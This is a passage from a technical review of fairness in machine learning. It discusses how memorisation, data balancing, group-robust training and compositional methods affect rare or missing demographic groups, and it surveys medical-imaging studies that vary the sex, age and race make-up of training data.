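Memorising has most to offer when the link between features and label differs between groups. Suppose applicants take a test in English, which most of group B speaks as a second language. People from group A who score 55 are unqualified, while people from group B with the same score are qualified. The training data include 100 people from group A with this score and ten from group B. In the generalised context model, leaving out people with other scores, a new applicant from group B who scores 55 has a chance of acceptance of

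10 / (10 + 100b)

where b is again the factor by which a difference in group reduces similarity. The table compares her with a qualified applicant from group B in the earlier example, whose cell was missing.

| | b = 1 (group ignored) | b = 0.2 | b = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rule for both groups, cell missing | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Different rule, ten examples in the cell | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

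The same value of b gives the worst result in the first case and the best in the second. A classifier that ignored group membership would reject nearly everyone in group B with this score, even though ten correctly labelled examples show that rejecting them is wrong.

A rule-based learner could also get this right by adding group membership to its rule. But a learner that allows some training errors might treat the ten applicants as noise, because a rule that rejects everyone with this score is right for 100 people out of 110.

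### Fitting rare examples without learning from them

The evidence against memorisation comes from tasks where one rule works for everyone. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) varied model size on CelebA hair colour and on Waterbirds. They gave rare cells extra weight in training so that each cell counted equally. The table shows error in the worst cell.

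| | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, smallest network | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA, large networks | 0% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds, best small model | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds, large models | 0% | 42.4% at best |

The large networks fitted every blond man in the training data but misclassified most new ones. Their average accuracy was still higher than that of the small networks, so a developer who looked only at the average would have chosen the large ones.

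Sagawa and colleagues suggest that large networks tend towards whichever solution requires the least memorising, which can favour a shortcut. In 90% of their 3,000 artificial training examples, a clear but spurious feature matched the label. A network that relies on this feature has to memorise the 300 exceptions. The features that determined the label were noisy, and even the best use of them misclassifies about 16% of examples, which leaves around 480 to memorise. The shortcut therefore requires less memorising, but it fails on new examples where the spurious feature and the label don't match. If every combination of spurious feature and label were equally common, the shortcut would leave 1,500 exceptions, and in that case larger models did better on the worst-performing combination.

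So memorising harmed small groups indirectly, by letting the network reach zero training error without learning the features that work for every group. A small network lacks the capacity to memorise the exceptions, and giving them extra weight forces it to learn those features.

Small networks are not always safer, however. Without the extra weight, the worst cell had high error at every network size. When the researchers instead discarded examples until the cells were equal in size, larger networks did better than small ones, with a worst-cell error of 15.1% on CelebA. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025), a theoretical study of training without extra weights, proves that relying on a spurious feature can improve predictions on test data with the same correlation. Tuning a classifier for average accuracy on such data can therefore increase its reliance on that feature.

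### Memorisation in a few neurons

*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "spurious memorization" for when a network classifies rare training examples correctly by memorising them in a small part of the model. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and switched off the one, two or three neurons (in this network, whole channels) with the largest gradients. Training accuracy changed by up to 12 points on the rare combinations of bird type and background, and by about 2 points on the common ones.

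If these neurons only stored training examples, switching them off should barely affect test accuracy. In one test, switching off the three neurons with the largest weights lowered training accuracy on waterbirds on land by 10.7 points and changed test accuracy by only 0.3. But there are only 56 such training images, so the 10.7-point drop represents six images. For landbirds on water, switching off neurons in the same way affected test accuracy slightly more than training accuracy. The network's training accuracies on the two rare groups were also only 48% and 70% before any neurons were switched off, so there was less memorisation to find.

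You and colleagues then tried to remove the effect through training. They made a copy of the network with the most prominent 0.01% of neurons switched off, and trained the original to produce features that matched the copy's. Worst-group accuracy rose from 64% to 81% on Waterbirds and from 47% to 58% on CelebA. But the procedure also changed the loss function, and with the usual loss the gain on Waterbirds was 7 points instead of 17. Repeating the procedure with randomly chosen neurons would show how much of the gain depends on which neurons are switched off.

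Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025) test this more directly in *FairDropout*. They divided one layer of a network into shared neurons, which every training example used, and memorising neurons, of which each example used only its own random selection. This is meant to confine whatever is peculiar to an example to the memorising neurons, which can then be switched off for new cases. On CelebA, the same trained network had a worst-group accuracy of about 45% with the memorising neurons on and about 80% with them off.

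The weights were identical in both tests, so the difference must come from the neurons that were switched off. Those neurons may have stored individual faces or the link between being male and not being blond, which would also make the network worse on blond men. The result also depended on the settings. In another set of runs, worst-group accuracy ranged from 56% to 72% as the proportion of shared neurons fell from a half to a fifth.

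FairDropout beat ordinary training on all five benchmarks in the study, but some of the gains were small. On chest X-rays, where the cells combined diagnosis with race and gender, worst-group accuracy rose from 68.6% to 70.6%. The smallest cell had 7,846 images, so it was not really the kind of rare subpopulation the long-tail argument is about. Nanfack and Belilovsky cite Feldman's work as a reason to investigate where memorisation is beneficial.

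### Why both sides can be right

The two sides compare memorising with different alternatives. In Feldman's model, the alternative is guessing, because nothing else in the data reveals a rare subpopulation's label. In the experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, the alternative is learning features that work in every cell. Learning to recognise blond hair is better than memorising a blond man's label. But if a test score of 55 means something different in group B, a classifier may have no alternative to memorising that.

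They also differ on how much a memorised example helps with new cases. To prove their theorem, Sagawa and colleagues gave every training example its own random features, almost unrelated to those of any other example. Their model can memorise an example through these features without changing its predictions for anyone else, including new members of the cell, so in Feldman's terms λ is close to zero. For nearest neighbours with well-separated subpopulations, λ is 1. Real networks fall in between, and a small group whose members are far apart in the feature space is likely to have a low λ even when the classifier fits all of the group's training examples.

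Error on new blond men is high, but it might have been even higher if the network had not memorised the blond men in the training data. Researchers could test this with Feldman and Zhang's method, by training many networks on random samples of CelebA and measuring how much each blond man in the training data raises accuracy on blond men in the test data. A large increase would support keeping and memorising rare examples, while a small one would support methods like FairDropout.

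A missing cell has no examples to memorise, so the long-tail argument offers it no direct protection. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising may help indirectly, because a model that has memorised rare features separately may be able to combine them. A qualified applicant from group B would benefit only if the model stored "qualified" and "group B" separately. If it memorised "unqualified and from group B" as a unit, as the kernel machines studied by Lippl and Stachenfeld partly did, more memorising would count against her.

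## Training methods tested on missing and rare groups

Most training methods meant to protect small groups change how much each training example counts, either by discarding examples from large cells or by giving more weight to examples from small ones. This can help a rare cell a great deal, but a missing cell has no examples to keep or weight, so protecting it requires an assumption about how the cells are related.

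### Discarding data until the cells are equal

Subsampling keeps only as many examples from each cell as the smallest cell contains. In the CelebA hair-colour task, the smallest cell is blond men, with 1,387 images, so subsampling keeps 5,548 of the 162,770 training images, or 3.4%.

The generalised context model helps to explain why this can work. Suppose the training data contain five qualified applicants from group B in addition to the original 400, with a = 0.2 and b = 0.05. A new one has a 0.42 chance of acceptance, so a classifier that picks the more likely label rejects her. If we keep only five people from each cell, her chance becomes

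(1 + b) / ((1 + b)(1 + a)) = 1 / (1 + a) = 0.83

The factor b cancels, so group membership no longer affects the decision, however strongly it affects similarity. But if her cell is empty, equalising the other three lowers her chance from 0.32 to 0.19.

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues compared subsampling with other methods on benchmarks where every cell has some examples. MultiNLI is the dataset of sentence pairs in which words like "never" suggest a contradiction. The figures are worst-group accuracies.

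| Training method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% |
| Subsampling by cell | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% |
| Reweighting by cell | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% |
| Group-robust optimisation | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% |

Results from repeated runs of the same method had standard deviations of up to about four points, so the small differences between the last three methods on CelebA and Waterbirds are weak evidence that one is better than another.

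*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2023) explains why discarding 97% of the data can help, for linear classifiers that place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples on either side. Only the most extreme examples affect such a boundary, and those in a large cell tend to lie further from the cell's mean than those in a small one. The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.5 for the largest of ten. With 1,000 examples on one side and ten on the other, the boundary therefore moves about 0.85 standard deviations towards the small cell, and more of that cell's new members fall on the wrong side. Cutting both cells to ten examples puts the boundary back in the middle, on average.

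How much discarding examples helps depends on the tails of the data. If a feature is bounded, the most extreme values in a large cell are hardly further out than those in a small one, so discarding examples helps little.

### Reweighting

Reweighting keeps all the data but draws examples from each cell equally often during training. In the generalised context model, it has the same effect as subsampling. In other classifiers, the effect may fade as training continues. If a linear classifier can separate the training labels perfectly and trains for long enough without regularisation, it ends up with the boundary that is furthest from the nearest examples. Reweighting doesn't change how far examples are from the boundary, so it doesn't affect the final result. Subsampling still can, because it may discard some of the nearest examples.

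Idrissi and colleagues found a similar pattern in neural networks. With only weak regularisation (a small penalty on large weights and no early stopping), worst-group accuracy averaged over their benchmarks fell by 12 points for reweighting but by only 1.5 for subsampling. Stopping early makes reweighting more like subsampling, because after drawing 162,770 CelebA images with reweighting, a network has seen each blond man about 29 times but fewer than half of the non-blond women.

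### Group-robust optimisation

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group-robust training for short, adjusts the weights as it goes. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a measure of error, over all examples. Group-robust training minimises the loss in whichever cell is currently worst:

minimise over f: max over q of Σ q_g × (average loss of f in cell g)

The weights q_g are at least zero and sum to one. During training, cells with a high loss get more weight.

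This flexibility seems to explain its large lead on MultiNLI. Only 7% of the sentence pairs contain one of the negation words, so a classifier has to learn other features anyway. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic for such a mild spurious correlation, since subsampling leaves just 9,126 of 206,175 sentence pairs.

Group-robust training has to leave out a missing cell, because the cell's average loss is zero divided by zero. Suppose the missing cell is qualified applicants from group B. A network that rejects all of them but is right about everyone else can have a loss close to zero in the other three cells, so group-robust training would not correct the error.

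### Removing a cell from the benchmarks

Mahajan and colleagues tested this by removing one cell at a time from the training and validation data, but not from the test data. The table gives worst-group accuracy with every cell present, then its average over the four versions with one cell removed. Logit adjustment is an earlier method that shifts the classifier's scores to offset how common each combination was in training. Compositional risk minimisation is Mahajan and colleagues' own method.

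| Training method | CelebA, complete | CelebA, one cell removed | Waterbirds, complete | Waterbirds, one cell removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.0% | 39.0% | 62.3% | 43.0% |
| Group-robust | 91.0% | 67.8% | 87.3% | 42.3% |
| Supervised logit adjustment | 86.7% | 57.4% | 89.7% | 77.3% |
| Compositional risk minimisation | 89.0% | 81.8% | 86.0% | 78.7% |

On Waterbirds, group-robust training lost its whole advantage over ordinary training once a cell was missing.

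The averages hide large differences between cells. These are the results for CelebA:

| Cell removed | Ordinary | Group-robust | Compositional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 37.7% | 75.0% | 81.0% |
| Non-blond men | 86.7% | 72.7% | 85.0% |
| Blond women | 4.0% | 71.7% | 73.3% |
| Blond men | 27.7% | 51.7% | 88.0% |

Deleting every image of a non-blond man raised the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training from 52.0% to 86.7%, although these images were 41% of the data. Without them, being male no longer predicted "not blond". This fits the earlier experiment, in which adding non-blond men made networks worse at recognising blond men. Group-robust training did less well on the reduced dataset, probably because it gave extra weight to the blond men, who were now the only men in the data.

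The results from Mahajan and colleagues may understate how well ordinary training can do. It scored 52.0% on the complete CelebA data in their study, compared with 79.7% in the earlier study by Idrissi and colleagues. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 settings per method and chose between them by worst-group accuracy, while Mahajan and colleagues tried five and chose by average accuracy over the cells. The earlier study's best setting for ordinary training also used a penalty on large weights 100 times stronger than any that Mahajan and colleagues allowed. Comparisons within each table are therefore safer than comparisons between the two studies.

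### Compositional risk minimisation

#### Additive energies

Compositional risk minimisation assumes that label and group each make their own contribution to how a case looks. An energy is a number that is low when a case fits a description well. The method has one energy function for each label and one for each group, and the distribution of cases in a cell depends on their sum:

p(x | y, a) = exp(−E₁(x, y) − E₂(x, a)) / Z(y, a)

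Here x is the features of a case, y is its label and a is its group. The constant Z makes the probabilities in each cell add up to one.

Mahajan and colleagues write each cell as a row of ones and zeros. For the job applicants, the four positions can stand for qualified, unqualified, group A and group B. The missing cell is then a combination of the other three:

(1, 0, 0, 1) = (1, 0, 1, 0) − (0, 1, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 0, 1)

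In words, qualified B equals qualified A minus unqualified A plus unqualified B. The three weights, +1, −1 and +1, sum to one, which makes this an affine combination. All the cells that can be written in this way form the affine hull of the training cells. The energies combine in the same way, so the distribution of the missing cell follows from the other three:

p(x | qualified, B) ∝ p(x | qualified, A) × p(x | unqualified, B) / p(x | unqualified, A)

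Suppose test scores follow a bell curve of the same width for qualified and unqualified people in both groups. In group A, qualified people average 70 points and unqualified people average 50. Unqualified people in group B average 40, because the test is not in their first language. The formula predicts an average of 70 − 50 + 40 = 60 for qualified people in group B. The best cut-off would be 60 for group A but 50 for group B, and a single cut-off at 60 would reject half of group B's qualified applicants. The method can therefore account for group differences that a single rule would miss.

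However, it cannot allow for every difference. If qualified people in group B typically hold a certificate that nobody else has, that certificate does not appear in the other three cells.

#### The two training steps

In the first step, a network learns to predict label and group together. The score for each cell in the training data is

−E₁(x, y) − E₂(x, a) + log(share of the training data) − B(y, a)

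where B is a learned number for each cell that takes the place of log Z. The network cannot learn B for a cell with no examples.

The second step calculates the term B for every cell, including the missing one, from the training examples alone. The constant Z is a sum of exp(−energy) over all possible cases. The method can estimate this sum by weighting each training example in inverse proportion to how common such cases are in the training data. It then replaces each cell's share of the training data with the share expected in use, which Mahajan and colleagues assume is equal for all cells. To decide whether someone is qualified, it adds the probabilities of "qualified, A" and "qualified, B".

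They illustrate the effect with four round clouds of points, each with a standard deviation of 1, at the corners of a square with sides 2 units long. If the training data contain equal numbers of points from only three of the clouds, the best possible classifier for those data gives a typical member of the fourth a 0.47 chance of the correct label. After the second step, that chance rises to 0.88, the same as for typical members of the other three.

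Both parts of the second step matter. When Mahajan and colleagues kept the learned values of B instead of recalculating them, average worst-group accuracy fell from 81.8% to 58.9% on CelebA and from 78.7% to 55.7% on Waterbirds.

#### Why the method cannot go beyond the hull

Suppose the training data contain only qualified people from group A and unqualified people from group B. We can add any function h(x) to the energy for "qualified" and subtract it from the energy for "group A". The total energy for qualified A stays the same, and unqualified B does not involve either term, so the model fits the training data equally well. But the total for qualified B changes by h(x), so the data are compatible with almost any distribution for qualified people from group B.

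Adding unqualified people from group A removes this freedom. To keep their total energy unchanged, we would also have to add h(x) to the energy for "unqualified", and then subtract h(x) from the energy for "group B" to keep the total for unqualified B the same. The total for qualified B would then also stay the same, because the changes to the energies for "qualified" and "group B" cancel.

Mahajan and colleagues prove the general result for two attributes. If we link every pair of training cells that share a label or a group, the hull consists of every combination of a label and a group that appear in the same linked cluster. For any cell outside the hull, some models fit the training data perfectly and still get that cell wrong.

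The method cannot be applied to a group absent from the training data, because it has no energy function for that group. It learns what group B looks like from the group's unqualified members, the same people whose examples misled the exemplar-based learner.

The hull grows quickly as training cells are added. CelebA's 40 yes-or-no attributes have about a trillion possible combinations. By the bound in the proof, about 3,300 combinations drawn at random would be enough, with 95% probability, for the hull to include them all. But the combinations missing from real data are unlikely to be random. The guarantee also assumes that the energies are additive and that the network has learned the training cells perfectly.

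#### How strong are the results?

The clearest gains are on CelebA, where compositional risk minimisation beat the next best method by 14 points on average. A harder version adds hats, glasses and earrings as attributes, making 32 cells. On that version, compositional risk minimisation reached 63.2%, compared with 34.3% for the next best method and 0.9% for ordinary training.

On Waterbirds, its average lead over logit adjustment was 1.4 points, which is within the margin of error for three runs. The lead was larger when each method was compared on its own least favourable version, where worst-group accuracy was 73.0%, against 69.0% for logit adjustment.

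When no cell is missing, the method performs slightly worse than group-robust training on both datasets. It also needs a group label for every training example, which Mahajan and colleagues call a key limitation.

Assuming equal cells is a decision to give people in rare cells more weight and accept more errors overall. On CelebA, giving the method the true shares of the test data instead of equal ones raised its average accuracy from 91.1% to 94.3% but lowered its worst-group accuracy from 81.8% to 34.1%. The employer's 1,000 real applicants include 20 qualified and 230 unqualified people from group B. For someone who clearly belongs to group B, assuming equal cells multiplies the odds of being judged qualified by 11.5. This makes the method less likely to reject the 20 qualified people, but also more likely to accept unqualified people when the evidence is weak.

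### Methods that need fewer group labels

Developers often do not know which group each person in the training data belongs to. According to *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024), balancing only the labels, so that each has the same number of examples, can be surprisingly effective. In the study by Idrissi and colleagues, balancing labels by reweighting examples raised average worst-group accuracy from 73.5% to 76.2%, but balancing them by discarding examples with the more common label lowered it to 69.6%.

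In Waterbirds, for example, landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 3,682 to 1,113, so equalising the labels means discarding about 70% of the landbirds. The rare group of landbirds on water then shrinks from 184 images to about 56.

Another approach retrains only the last layer of a trained network, which turns the learned features into a decision. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) reports large improvements in worst-group accuracy even when only a small proportion of the retraining data comes from the worst cell. This result does not cover missing cells, which have no examples to include in the retraining data.

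Group labels are also useful for choosing between trained networks. When Idrissi and colleagues chose networks by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, every method lost at least ten points. A cell missing from the training data is usually missing from the validation data too, so worst-group accuracy can't account for it even if every example has a group label.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, look for rare cells automatically. Their method treats an example as part of a minority if it lies closer to the centre of another label's examples than to the centre of its own label's examples. It then estimates where the label's centre would be if minority and majority were equally common, and adjusts the features to match. Worst-group accuracy improved by more than 20% over ordinary training. But the method skips any label in which it finds no minority examples,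 so it would skip "qualified" if the training data contained no qualified members of group B. Because it learns a single adjustment for all labels, what it learns from unqualified applicants might still apply to qualified ones, although a missing cell would be a demanding test of that.

### Choosing the examples in a prompt

With in-context learning, a developer can change the labelled examples without retraining the model. *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji, 2025) studied transformers built for tables of data. These models were trained on many other tables, most of them artificial. Given some labelled rows from a new table, they predict the labels of further rows.

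Kenfack and colleagues compared a random choice of examples with three alternatives:

- Balancing uses equal numbers of examples from each group.
- Correlation removal subtracts from every feature the part that group membership predicts linearly.
- Uncertainty selection keeps only people whose group is hard to guess from their other features. A separate model guesses each person's group, and the method keeps those for whom it cannot rule out either group with 95% confidence.

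The table shows the results for TabPFN, one of the three models, when predicting whether people earn over $50,000 and whether annotators marked CelebA celebrities as attractive. The gaps are between men and women, in percentage points.

| Examples | Income: accuracy | Selection rate gap | True positive rate gap | CelebA: accuracy | Selection rate gap | True positive rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
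| Random | 80.8% | 14.2 | 5.5 | 80.6% | 14.5 | 12.0 |
| Balanced | 81.0% | 14.1 | 5.4 | 80.5% | 15.1 | 13.2 |
| Correlation removed | 81.4% | 26.8 | 27.4 | 80.5% | 13.2 | 9.0 |
| Uncertain group | 80.1% | 8.9 | 3.3 | 79.9% | 10.0 | 3.5 |

Kenfack and colleagues balanced the groups, which made almost no difference. This is not surprising, because equal numbers of men and women can still have very different shares of high earners, leaving the link between group and label as strong as before. The successful methods in the study by Idrissi and colleagues instead balanced the combinations of group and label.

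Correlation removal backfired on the income data, raising TabPFN's accuracy at identifying a person's sex from 77% to 100%. Features such as age are whole numbers, so subtracting a different amount for men and women probably leaves fractions that reveal a person's sex. When Kenfack and colleagues transformed only the examples and left the new cases unchanged, that accuracy dropped to 54%, and TabPFN's predictions became fairer than with random examples.

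Uncertainty selection had the smallest true positive rate gap in both columns of the table that measure it, and it lowered accuracy by less than one point. This makes sense for an exemplar-based learner, because the method drops the people whose features mark their group most clearly, so the remaining examples are less similar by group. The method did worse on a task about public health insurance, where accuracy fell by three points and the true positive rate gap grew from 5.1 to 7.8, though both gaps varied by about four points between runs.

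Uncertainty selection could also harm a group whose qualified members look different from those in other groups, since their examples would be among the first removed. None of these experiments removed every example from a cell, so they offer no direct evidence about how classifiers extrapolate to an empty one.

Kenfack and colleagues compare two 2024 methods for language models on a standard income dataset. Bhaila and colleagues use extra, artificially generated data to guide the choice of examples. With LLaMA-2-13B, their method reduced the selection rate gap from 14 points to 8 and the true positive rate gap from 11 to 3, with almost no loss of accuracy. Hu, Liu and Du give priority to examples from the minority group. With GPT-3.5, the gaps under their method were 6.6 and 10.9 points, but the comparison includes no figures for GPT-3.5 with randomly chosen examples. Both models are several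 generations old. Because language models differ so much in whether they copy the closest example or follow the rule, a selection method that works for one may do little for another.

### Does helping one cell harm the others?

Raising accuracy in the worst cell usually lowers average accuracy. On the complete CelebA data, group-robust training raised the lowest accuracy in any cell from 52.0% to 91.0% but lowered average accuracy from 95.7% to 92.0%. If blond men were the worst cell under ordinary training, as they usually are, the group-robust classifier correctly labelled about 70 more of the 180 blond men in the test set but made roughly 800 more errors among the other 19,782 people.

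Discarding data can also eliminate small subgroups. Subsampling CelebA by hair colour and sex keeps only 1.9% of the non-blond women. If only ten of them share a rare characteristic, such as a particular combination of age and ethnicity, there is an 82% chance that all ten are discarded. Worst-group accuracy may not reveal this loss if the test groups are defined only by hair colour and sex. This seems a good reason to prefer reweighting or group-robust training, with strong regularisation, whenever large groups contain small subgroups.

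Discarding examples more selectively may avoid much of the damage. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection*, object that balancing can remove large portions of a dataset. Their method estimates which training examples cause the failures on minority groups and removes only those. In the worked example with b = 0.05, cutting the unqualified members of group B from 100 to 40 is enough to get a qualified member accepted, and lowers an unqualified member's chance of correct rejection only from 0.98 to 0.96. However, a developer needs labelled people from the affected cell to measure the failures and find the harmful examples. Adding those people to the training data may be enough on its own to fix the failures.

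## Experiments that change the demographic make-up of training data

Researchers in medicine and face recognition have varied how much of the training data comes from each demographic group, sometimes removing a group entirely, and then tested the classifier on every group. These experiments use real patients and demographic groups instead of stand-ins such as hair colour. Most add or remove a whole group rather than one combination of group and label, so they provide more evidence about absent and rare groups than about missing combinations.

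### What AUC measures

Medical studies usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC (some papers write AUROC). A classifier gives each patient a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as positive. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under it is equal to a simple probability, with ties counting as half:

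AUC = P(a random patient with the disease scores higher than a random patient without it)

An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means guessing.

Because AUC depends only on ranking, a group can have a high AUC and still receive many wrong decisions. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) explains that two groups with the same AUC will have different true and false positive rates at a shared threshold if one group's scores are higher overall. The worked example with a missing cell is an extreme case. With b = 0.05, the classifier scores qualified members of group B above unqualified ones, so the group's AUC is 1, but a threshold of one half rejects every qualified member. A study that reports only each group's AUC could miss the harm that an exemplar-based learner does to people in a missing cell.

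### Chest X-rays with changing shares of women

For *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020), Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues trained networks to detect 14 conditions in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. They varied the proportion of training images that came from women (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%) while keeping the total number of images the same. The sets of male and female images contained equal numbers of cases of each disease. They repeated the experiment on 20 random splits of the data and tested each network on men and women separately.

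Networks trained on only one sex consistently had a lower AUC on the other. Even when a sex made up a quarter of the training images, its average AUC across all diseases was significantly lower than with balanced training. Two other types of network and a second collection of X-rays showed the same tendency. Disease was equally common in both sexes in the training data, so a spurious correlation between sex and disease can't explain the drop.

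Balanced training worked about as well for each sex as training on that sex alone, although it replaced half of the same-sex images with images of the other sex. Larrazabal and colleagues conclude that diversity provides additional information, but half of the same-sex images may already have been enough. In ten dimensions, halving a group's examples increases the distance between nearest neighbours by only 7%, so even an exemplar-based learner might lose little. Training on only the remaining same-sex images would show whether images of the other sex compensated for the missing ones.

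Comparisons between existing datasets support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports results for people over 65 in three collections. This group made up 32% and 63% of patients in two collections, where performance was moderate. In the third it made up 12%, and the network wrongly flagged about nine in ten older people who did not have the disease. But the collections differ in much more than age, so the small share of older patients may not be the cause.

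### A COVID-19 study with eleven sex ratios

Álvarez-Rodríguez, de Moura and colleagues (2022), in *Does imbalance in chest X-ray datasets produce biased deep learning approaches*, found almost no effect of sex. They trained networks to distinguish 700 X-rays of COVID-19 patients from 700 other X-rays. The share of men among the COVID-19 patients went from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points, while the other class always had 350 men and 350 women. At each end of the range, one combination of sex and diagnosis was missing, which is the partial-exposure condition. For example, when all the COVID-19 patients were men, the data included women without COVID-19 but none with it.

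Mean accuracy stayed between 97.0% and 98.9% across all eleven ratios and three versions of the task. This is less convincing evidence against exemplar-based generalisation than it appears, because the design has two weaknesses.

The researchers did not report accuracy separately for men and women, and the test images appear to come from the same 1,400 images as the training set. If so, the test for the all-male condition included no women with COVID-19, and a network could have classified every woman as healthy without losing any accuracy.

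Second, all the COVID-19 images came from one collection and all the others came from another. A network could score well by recognising small differences between the collections, such as how each hospital processes its images, without using signs of disease or the patient's sex.

The same researchers also trained on one age range at a time, with both classes drawn from that range, and tested on the rest. Accuracy fell slightly as the patients' ages moved further from those in the training data. The researchers suggest that older patients are also harder to diagnose because their X-rays more often show rib damage, tubes and other medical devices. Sample size may matter too, since the task of separating COVID-19 patients from people without lung disease had 1,496 images per class for people in their sixties but only 105 for those aged 80 or over.

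### Equal numbers of men and women, unequal disease

Knopp, Bender and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models*, kept the numbers of men and women equal and changed who was ill. Their networks diagnosed peripheral artery disease, which narrows the arteries in the legs, from photoacoustic images of the calf. These images record the sound that tissue gives off when it absorbs pulses of light. Each training set had 48 people:

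| Ratio of diseased men to diseased women | Healthy women | Diseased women | Healthy men | Diseased men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| 5 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| No diseased women | 24 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

Each of the four sets contains 24 women and 24 men, and 24 healthy and 24 diseased people, so all four would look balanced to someone who checked only these totals.

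Networks trained on the last set had an AUC 0.21 lower on a balanced test set than on test patients with the same mix as the training data. Networks trained on the balanced set performed consistently on every mix. Knopp and colleagues also examined how the networks represented patients. In a representative network trained on the last set, men and women were about three times as far apart as in one trained on balanced data (6.2 compared with 2.1), while the distance between healthy and diseased people hardly changed. In the generalised context model, this corresponds to a lower b, because a difference in sex reduced similarity more.

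The last set corresponds to the cue-conflict condition. A rule-based learner could also fail in that condition by choosing sex as its one feature, so the result does not show that the network used exemplars. The result is also imprecise, since with 147 participants the 95% interval for the balanced network's AUC of 0.79 ran from 0.60 to 0.94.

### Balancing by inventing patients or leaving them out

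Straw, Rees and Nachev (2024), in *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction*, balanced two small datasets of heart patients by sex and got opposite results. The first dataset covers 299 people with heart failure, 105 of them women, and records who died. The second covers coronary artery disease. To balance the sexes, they used SMOTE, which creates artificial patients by interpolating between real ones. They then trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and averaged the results over 100 runs.

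| | Heart failure, original | Heart failure, balanced | Coronary disease, original | Coronary disease, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, everyone | 84.2% | 76.0% | 85.7% | 87.7% |
| Women with the outcome whom the model missed | 36.0% | 85.3% | 24.9% | 4.8% |
| Men with the outcome whom the model missed | 28.5% | 67.4% | 13.2% | 12.5% |

Balancing removed most of the missed diagnoses among women in the coronary data, but in the heart failure data it made the model nearly useless at predicting deaths in either sex. Straw and colleagues point out that artificial patients add no new information, and suggest that the signs of disease may conflict between men and women. They also accept that one sex's outcomes may be harder to predict.

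The heart failure figures may have a simpler explanation. The mix of test patients seems to have changed along with the training data, which makes the two columns hard to compare. In the original data, 32% of the women died, so a model that misses 85% of those deaths can be at most 72% accurate for women, but the reported accuracy is 78%.

*Sex-specific machine learning classification models improve outcome prediction for abdominal aortic aneurysms* balanced its data by leaving out men rather than adding synthetic data for women. The researchers matched each woman with a man whose aneurysm had a similar diameter. In the first of the models they compared, AUC rose from 0.83 to 0.90 for women and from 0.76 to 0.78 for men. Matching on diameter also makes the two sexes more alike in how advanced their disease is, so equal numbers may not explain all of the improvement.

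### Gaps that do not follow the training data

If uneven data were the only cause of uneven accuracy, changing the data should move the accuracy gap in a predictable direction. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) found that this happened for sex but not for age. They started from 35,884 images of benign and malignant skin lesions, with at most one per patient. They used linear programming to select training sets with exact proportions of each sex and age group, and tested the networks on balanced sets.

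Raumanns and colleagues found that networks performed best on patients of one sex when trained only on that sex, and that adding men to mostly female data improved results for men. But accuracy was highest for younger patients whatever the age mix of the training data. They conclude that the sex gap, unlike the age gap, comes mainly from the data.

They also tried two ways of narrowing the gaps. One trained the network to predict the patient's sex or age as well as the diagnosis, and the other penalised it for keeping information about either. The second method should suit an exemplar-based learner, because hiding sex brings b closer to 1. But both methods narrowed or closed the sex gap in balanced and mostly female data, and neither did much in mostly male data. Since the first method encourages the network to keep information about sex and the second discourages it, the improvement probably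 did not come from hiding sex.

A performance gap can also appear when women and men are equally represented in each diagnostic group. *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection* (Klingenberg, Stark and colleagues, 2023) used brain scans from 216 women and 216 men of closely matched ages. Each sex included 153 healthy people and 63 with Alzheimer's disease. The average of the true positive and true negative rates was 87.6% for women and 79.1% for men, and the AUC was 0.95 for women and 0.86 for men. Clinical tests showed little difference in disease severity between the sexes, so severity is unlikely to explain the gap.

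The difference is less certain than its very small p-values imply. Each test set had only 18 people with Alzheimer's disease, about nine of each sex. The 50 trained networks also shared the same pool of patients, but the significance tests treated their results as independent.

Even large imbalances sometimes have little effect. *The influence of sample size and covariate distributions on neuroanatomical normative modeling* describes models that predict the typical value of a brain measurement for a given age and sex. When the training data included up to ten times as many people of one sex as the other, errors tended to be slightly lower for the more common sex. A model with few parameters can learn from both sexes at once if they follow a similar pattern.

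### Face recognition trained on one racial category

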